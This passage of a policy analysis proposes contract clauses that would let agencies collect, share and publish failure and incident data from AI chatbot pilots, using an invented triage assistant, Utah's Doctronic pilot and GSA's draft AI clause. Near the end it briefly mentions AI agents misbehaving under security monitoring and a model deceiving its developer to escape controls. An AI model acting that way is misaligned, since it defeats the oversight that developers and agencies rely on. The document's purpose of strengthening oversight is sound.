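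The holder should also publish a list of requests, with the topic, the decision and the reason for any refusal. Suppose a supplier approves eight of ten requests but refuses the only two about eviction advice. Its approval rate would look generous, and only the list would show the pattern. The SHRP 2 figures on licence holders are a partial version of such a list, but they omit refusals. Applicants should be able to appeal to someone outside the programme.

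Publication needs its own rule because someone has to check results before they leave an enclave, and a nervous official could use that check to block publication. Under the SHRP 2 terms, researchers may keep and use the non-identifying summaries they produce without constraints from the data's holder. A chatbot pool could add that the reviewer may remove private details, test questions still in use and attack steps, but may not object to a finding. A supplier that thinks a finding is wrong could publish a reply alongside it.

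Cost can exclude people as effectively as a refusal. A large company can easily pay for a custom dataset, but a tenants' group or a doctoral student may not be able to. Harrington and Vermeulen make a similar point about AI research, and want developers to subsidise researchers' use of their models. A public pool could set aside part of its budget for applicants who can't pay. If too many qualify, it should probably choose among them by lottery, so that friendly applicants get no advantage.

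## What terms should a new pilot write?

Agencies can pool only the chatbot failure data they obtained from their suppliers, so the contract has to come first. In an invented example, a US state health agency pays $2 million for a six-month pilot of an AI triage assistant, which asks patients about their symptoms and suggests whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. The supplier built the assistant on another company's language model and runs it on its own servers.

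From January to June 2027, patients have 60,000 conversations with the assistant. Nurses and automated checks flag 240 failures, or one in 250. Eighteen of the failures are incidents. In four of these a patient is harmed, and in the other 14 a nurse catches dangerous advice before it harms anyone. Federal data clauses don't bind a state agency, so most of its rights depend on what it writes into the contract.

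The table gives a weak and a strong version of each clause, and a compromise that a sensible supplier might sign.

| Clause | Weak | Strong | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Monthly usage figures and a final report | Every log and operating record, live | Weekly logs in an open format, with operating records for the hour around each failure |
| Custody | Supplier keeps the logs; agency may ask to see them | Only the agency keeps them | Both keep copies |
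| Confidentiality | Supplier marks whatever it likes | Supplier may mark nothing | Supplier marks passages and gives reasons; an agency official decides |
| Comment | Publication needs the supplier's approval | Supplier sees the report when everyone does | 30 days to comment, with no veto |
| Incident notice | "Promptly", for serious harm | 24 hours, for every failure | 72 hours for harm and near misses; a weekly list of other failures |
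| Publication | At the agency's discretion | Everything within 30 days | Summary after 90 days; item-level results and rewritten failures after 12 months |
| Researcher access | If the supplier agrees | Any researcher, from the first day | Secure access after 90 days, through an independent committee |
| Training | Supplier may train any product | No training | Repairs to this product at once; other training after 12 months, on the published examples |
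| Exit and deletion | Duties end with the contract | Supplier can't leave early | 30 days' notice; supplier delivers everything up to the last conversation, then deletes on a schedule |
| Penalties | Agency may cancel | $10,000 for each late day | Agency holds back $200,000 until the data pass its checks |

### Which data, and who keeps them?

Suppliers and the federal government are already arguing over which AI records a customer should own. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments on a revised draft of its AI clause until 3 August. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes the draft's definitions, under which the government would own everything the model generates in performing the contract, including logs and metadata.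 The draft excludes technical data, such as processing times, that contain no government information or usage context.

The Coalition, whose members sell commercial products to the government, wants contractors to keep their telemetry and security logs as well, if these contain no government data. The triage supplier would want the same, because these records show how it runs its system for all its customers. But security monitoring exposed UK AISI's misbehaving agents, and telemetry could show a 40-second delay that might explain why a patient with chest pain gave up halfway through. Limiting delivery to the records for one hour around each of the 240 failures would meet most of the supplier's objection.

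Owning the logs doesn't give the agency a copy of them, so the contract also needs a delivery schedule. The contract should say that this schedule takes precedence over the supplier's standard terms, as GSA's draft does for its own clause.

The supplier may also object that it doesn't control the language model. The Coalition points out that most contractors use or integrate someone else's model and can't make its developer cooperate. GSA's approach is to pass obligations down the supply chain, and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note that these would reach developers who may not be party to the main contract. A state agency spending $2 million can't expect to bind those developers, but it can require the supplier to provide everything its own software sends to the model and gets back, along with the model's version number.

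#### An open format

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, found 31 formats for reporting evaluation results. They describe how one model, LLaMA 65B, had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test, because the evaluators had used different software. Their proposed format has five blocks:

- who ran the evaluation, and where the result came from;
- the model, and how the evaluator reached it;
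- the settings;
- the scores, and what they mean;
- optionally, the prompt, output and score for each item.

If nobody knows a setting, the format records that it is missing instead of assuming a default. Converters exist for several common testing programs, including Inspect AI, which UK AISI developed. The format can also store multi-turn conversations, so the triage logs would fit. But Batzner and colleagues designed the format for evaluations, so the agency would have to add the time of each conversation, the nurse's decision and any change to the software during the pilot. The supplier may complain about the cost of conversion, though it has to write the converter only once.

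#### The failures nobody flagged

The 240 flagged failures are only those that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, the agency should have nurses review a random sample of the other 59,760 conversations. If they read 1,000 and find five missed failures, the best estimate is about 300 missed failures among the 59,760, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 700. Adding the 240 flagged failures would bring the estimated total to about 540. At ten minutes per conversation, the review would take 167 hours, or about a month of one nurse's time.

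Utah already requires a random sample in its pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, the company sends monthly counts of accepted and denied requests. It also sends redacted excerpts from a random sample of successes and failures. The triage agency should draw the sample itself, so that the supplier can't influence which conversations the nurses read.

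#### Two copies

The agency's privacy officer would probably object to shared custody, because a second copy of 60,000 medical conversations could also be stolen. The supplier would object to giving up its copy, which it needs to run and repair the assistant. Both objections are reasonable, but if only the supplier has the logs, the agency can't investigate a failure that the supplier doesn't want examined.

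Two copies also make tampering easier to spot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing logs in a form that reveals unauthorised changes. A simple way is to calculate a digital fingerprint of each weekly file when it arrives, since any later edit would change the fingerprint. European agencies can adapt existing wording on logging, and the contracting parties define their rights to use the datasets, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*.

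### Who decides what is secret?

The weak version would let the supplier mark whole files as confidential and delay publication. The strong version prevents this, but it would expose the assistant's hidden instructions and filter design to rivals, so some good suppliers wouldn't bid.

Under the compromise, the supplier marks particular passages and gives a reason for each. A named agency official decides within ten working days, and the supplier then has another ten to go to court before release. Markings lapse after five years unless the supplier shows that a passage still matters. Nobody may mark the number of failures, their types, the software version or what happened in an incident. NHTSA's crash-reporting order similarly limits confidentiality claims to three fields.

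The supplier may fairly object that an agency official can't judge what is valuable to a software company, so the official should be able to consult an outside engineer who has promised confidentiality. Companies can also accept more openness than their lawyers first propose. For example, Utah promised to treat Doctronic's application as a protected record, but it has published the signed agreement with the company's proposal attached.

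Suppliers often ask to approve a report before publication, saying they only want to correct errors, but a right to comment is enough for that. In the triage pilot, the supplier delivers the last data 15 days after the pilot ends. The agency sends the supplier a draft on day 50, and comments are due on day 80. The agency corrects any factual mistakes and publishes on day 90, attaching the supplier's reply if they still disagree. The agency issues any urgent warning to patients without waiting for comments.

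### What goes into an incident report?

PubK Group reports that GSA's draft requires notice of incidents within 72 hours. The triage contract could use the same deadline. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under a definition like the EU's, which leaves out near misses, the triage agency would hear about four incidents at most, since nurses prevented the harm in the other 14. But the assistant gave dangerous advice in all 18 cases, and its quality has little to do with whether a nurse was watching. The supplier would still object to reporting near misses because they make its product look worse.

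Reporting all 240 failures within 72 hours would mean about nine reports a week, which both sides would find tiresome. The 72-hour deadline can apply to just the 18 incidents, which come to three a month. The other failures can go into a weekly list with one line each.

A supplier may also resist reporting early because it doesn't yet know the cause and fears admitting fault. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that addresses this by having the reporter file an initial report and add to it later, marking the dates as known, estimated or unknown. The table applies this approach to an invented incident from the last day of the pilot.

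| Field | Initial report, 3 July 2027 | Final report, 29 August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 June (estimated) | 11 June (known) |
| Detection | 30 June (known) | 30 June (known) |
| End | Unknown | 4 July (known) |
| What the assistant did | Told a patient with jaw pain and nausea to rest at home | Gave the same advice in seven conversations |
| Harm | One heart attack with delayed treatment | One patient harmed; six near misses |
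| Cause | Unknown | A software update on 11 June removed some warning signs from the hidden instructions |

Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several. In this example, the supplier would prefer to report one faulty update, while a critic would report seven dangerous conversations. The contract should require both numbers. Another hospital could then see that seven of the 18 incidents had the same cause, which is more useful than either count alone.

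Recording how each failure was discovered and redacting the reporter's details would also help. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a comparison of existing report forms, lists the method of discovery among the details a form may collect. In one study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. If people catch a large share of the triage failures too, the agency shouldn't cut the nurses' review time after the pilot. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) puts the submitter's details in redacted fields, which would let a nurse report a near miss without appearing in a public file.

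### Why publish more than the average?

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a flaw that an average score had concealed in a test meant to measure basic deduction. The test has 1,000 puzzles about which animals fear which. Analysis of many models' answers sorted the puzzles into groups that closely matched which animal was the correct answer. The models' scores therefore partly reflected which animals they tended to name. Similarly, a triage assistant that told everyone to see a doctor would look accurate in a month when most patients needed one.

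Utah's figures show how much an average can depend on the method. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

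A second opinion could only raise that figure, because the published account describes no second review of cases where the first doctor agreed with the AI. The first doctors may well have been right about nearly all of those cases, but an outsider can't check without the result for each one. Utah has since started an independent review.

For the triage pilot, the item-level results would be a table with one row for each conversation, showing the month, the patient's age group, the type of symptom, the advice and any verdict from a nurse. The table would leave out the conversation itself, but some rows could still identify people. Six months, eight age groups and 40 symptom types make 1,920 combinations, with an average of 31 conversations each, and the rare combinations would contain only one or two. The agency could merge combinations until each covers at least ten patients.

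Most of the work in releasing item-level triage records would be protecting patients, and the agency should budget for that from the start. The 2026 position paper argues that item-level release takes little extra work because the evaluator already has the model's responses, which is true for puzzles about animals but not for patient records. For the 240 failures, nurses would also write new conversations that show the same fault without using any patient's story, and the agency would publish these alongside the table.

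### Researchers and training

Researchers would dislike waiting 90 days, and the supplier would worry that one of them might work for a rival. An independent committee can address the supplier's worry by checking applicants' interests, and it should decide on applications within 20 working days. Approved researchers could read the flagged conversations in a secure enclave or use remote analysis for simple counts. Utah's main terms with Doctronic don't provide for outside researchers. That may be understandable in a first agreement, but adding such a provision later requires the company's consent.

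The supplier also needs some access for training. GSA's draft would ban using government data to train models, according to PubK Group, and a privacy officer might want the same ban for medical conversations. The compromise lets the supplier use redacted records to fix the tested product, but then requires a new test with cases that nurses wrote and withheld from the supplier.

The fresh test also guards against repairs that make the product less safe. In Utah, doctors judged that Doctronic's AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to approve. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help many patients, but the state would want to know whether the AI had also started approving renewals that it should refuse.

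Rivals would object if the supplier had a lasting head start, so the supplier may start general training only in month 12, and only on the rewritten failures, which rivals can then download too.

### Withdrawal, insolvency and deletion

A supplier that can't leave a failing pilot will probably charge more for the risk, or not bid. Utah lets either side end its agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic then owes a final written report within 30 days of the end date. The triage contract could require 30 days' notice to give the agency time to find another service for its patients. The agency keeps the data it already has, however the contract ends.

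Frequent delivery of the data is the best protection against the supplier's insolvency. If the supplier fails just before a delivery is due, the agency would lose about 2,300 conversations under a weekly schedule, 10,000 under a monthly one, and up to all 60,000 if the only delivery is at the end. The contract should also state that the supplier keeps its copy on the agency's behalf and can't sell it. Creditors would object to this term, but without it a bankruptcy administrator might regard the 60,000 medical conversations as one of the company's few valuable assets.

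The supplier deletes its copy of the conversations six months after the pilot, once repairs are finished. The agency keeps them for five years and then deletes all but the 18 incident logs, which injured patients may need in court. Some researchers will regret the loss, but the item-level table and rewritten failures remain.

### What should a late delivery cost?

Utah can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix any breach, and the agreement ends if Doctronic can't produce an adequate plan. Termination is a serious threat to a company that needs the exemption, but it is poorly suited to a minor breach such as a missing spreadsheet. A daily fine can be matched more closely to the breach, though it could ruin a small supplier over something like a dispute about a file format.

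It is simpler to hold back $200,000, or 10% of the price, which is the share that the Defense Department can withhold over unacceptable technical data. Software can check whether each file has the required fields, but a file that passes could still omit the worst conversations. The agency should therefore compare the logs with its own count of visits to the service. If the agency's website recorded 60,000 sessions and the supplier delivered logs for 59,100, the supplier has to account for the missing 900.

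A new pilot should penalize suppliers for late or missing incident reports, but never for the number of incidents, because a supplier that loses money for each incident will report fewer of them.

### What can each group see, and when?

All the dates in the table count from 30 June 2027, the day of the jaw-pain incident and the end of the pilot.

| Time | Approved researcher | Rival | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
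| 3 days | Same as the public | A warning, if its product may share the fault | A warning, if patients need to act |
| 90 days | All 240 failures, in a secure enclave | Same as the public | Summary report naming the product, with failures by type and the 18 incidents |
| 12 months | All 60,000 conversations, in the enclave | Same as the public, and may train on the rewritten failures | Item-level results and rewritten failures |
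| 5 years | The 18 incident logs, plus everything public | Same as the public | The supplier's old hidden instructions, unless it has renewed its claim |

Under these terms, competitors never get much more information than patients do, so the supplier's commercial risk is mostly that customers will learn how well its product works. The public gets failure counts and incident descriptions after three months but waits 12 months for further details, which might have helped another hospital sooner.

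### Two different cases

The table shows which terms change in two other cases. In the first, the agency is a national testing body that wants to test an unreleased frontier model for dangerous capabilities. In the second, the triage supplier is a firm of 12 people with no other product.

| Clause | Unreleased frontier model | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Agency records the tests on its own secure machines | Agency pays for the converter; delivery is daily |
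| Custody | Agency keeps the full logs; developer gets the failures | No change |
| Confidentiality | Attack steps and weapon instructions stay secret indefinitely | No change |
| Comment | 30 days, alongside a government security check | 45 days |
| Incident notice | 24 hours, including dangerous behaviour during tests | No change |
| Publication | Dates count from the model's release, or from 12 months after the test if that comes first | Summary on time; rewritten failures after 24 months |
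| Researcher access | Vetted researchers only | Nobody who works for a competitor |
| Training | Repairs allowed, but the developer never gets the held-out questions | No change to repairs; other training after 24 months |
| Exit | Agency keeps the logs and records that the developer left | No change to notice |
| Penalties | No money to hold back; agency may publish the breach | $50,000 held back instead of $200,000 |

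For the frontier model, the publication clause changes the most. The developer has a good reason to keep its next product secret until launch, but it could delay the launch indefinitely or use the model only inside the company. The 12-month limit stops it from keeping a dangerous result secret for as long as it likes.

The contract also has to define incidents more broadly than California's law does. The law's definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. The exception is sensible for a public reporting duty, because otherwise every successful test would trigger a report. But the pilot's test is meant to provoke that behaviour, so the testing body has to ask for the findings in the contract.

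For the small firm, the financial terms and timing change more than the openness requirements. A rival could quickly copy improvements to its only product, and $200,000 might be two months of wages. It is also more likely to become insolvent, though daily delivery would limit the agency's loss to about 330 conversations. The agency shouldn't delay the failure counts or incident notices, however, because patients face the same danger whatever the supplier's size.

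### Who can insist?

The triage agency has the most bargaining power before it chooses a supplier. It can publish its clauses with the invitation to bid and reject any offer that changes them. Once the agency has signed, the supplier can charge for every extra file, and cancelling would take away a service that patients have started to use.

Utah has more power than an ordinary buyer because Doctronic needs its permission. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that doctors were still checking every renewal, but stressed that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). A later State of Utah presentation lists changes made during the pilot, including third-party validation of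 the reported data and the removal of one drug.

But agencies with this much power don't always use it to get more data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic agreed to concentrate on core safety measures first and leave economic and public health outcomes for later, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. This order is sensible for a small office, though Doctronic may find it easier to negotiate the later measures once the pilot looks successful.

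Large buyers also have to make concessions. An early version of GSA's clause would have let the government use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft dropped this, added an exception for trade secrets in the documentation, and gave contractors a chance to fix breaches before termination. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed several changes but still wanted narrower ownership terms and a phased start. The draft kept the terms on output ownership and the ban on training, so GSA appears to have conceded the points it cared less about.

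The triage agency should make the same choice before negotiations begin. It most needs weekly data delivery, incident notices and no veto over publication, because it can't recover a deleted log or publish over a veto it has granted. It could give up the fixed date for researcher access, for example, and arrange access later if it has the data and hasn't promised to keep them secret.

A developer that volunteers an unreleased model can withdraw, because the testing body isn't paying it and it can sell the model without the test. To keep the developer involved, the body can offer expert testing, confidential treatment of the design and a delay before publication. A government that buys a lot of AI could also require its suppliers to take part, which would make the test less voluntary.

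If a developer still demands a veto over the report, refusing the test would uphold the principle that developers should not be able to block publication, but it could leave the government unaware that a new model can break into hospital networks. For a dangerous enough capability, a secret test is better than none. The testing body could then agree to keep the results secret but reserve the right to state, once the model is on sale, that it tested the model and the developer blocked the report.
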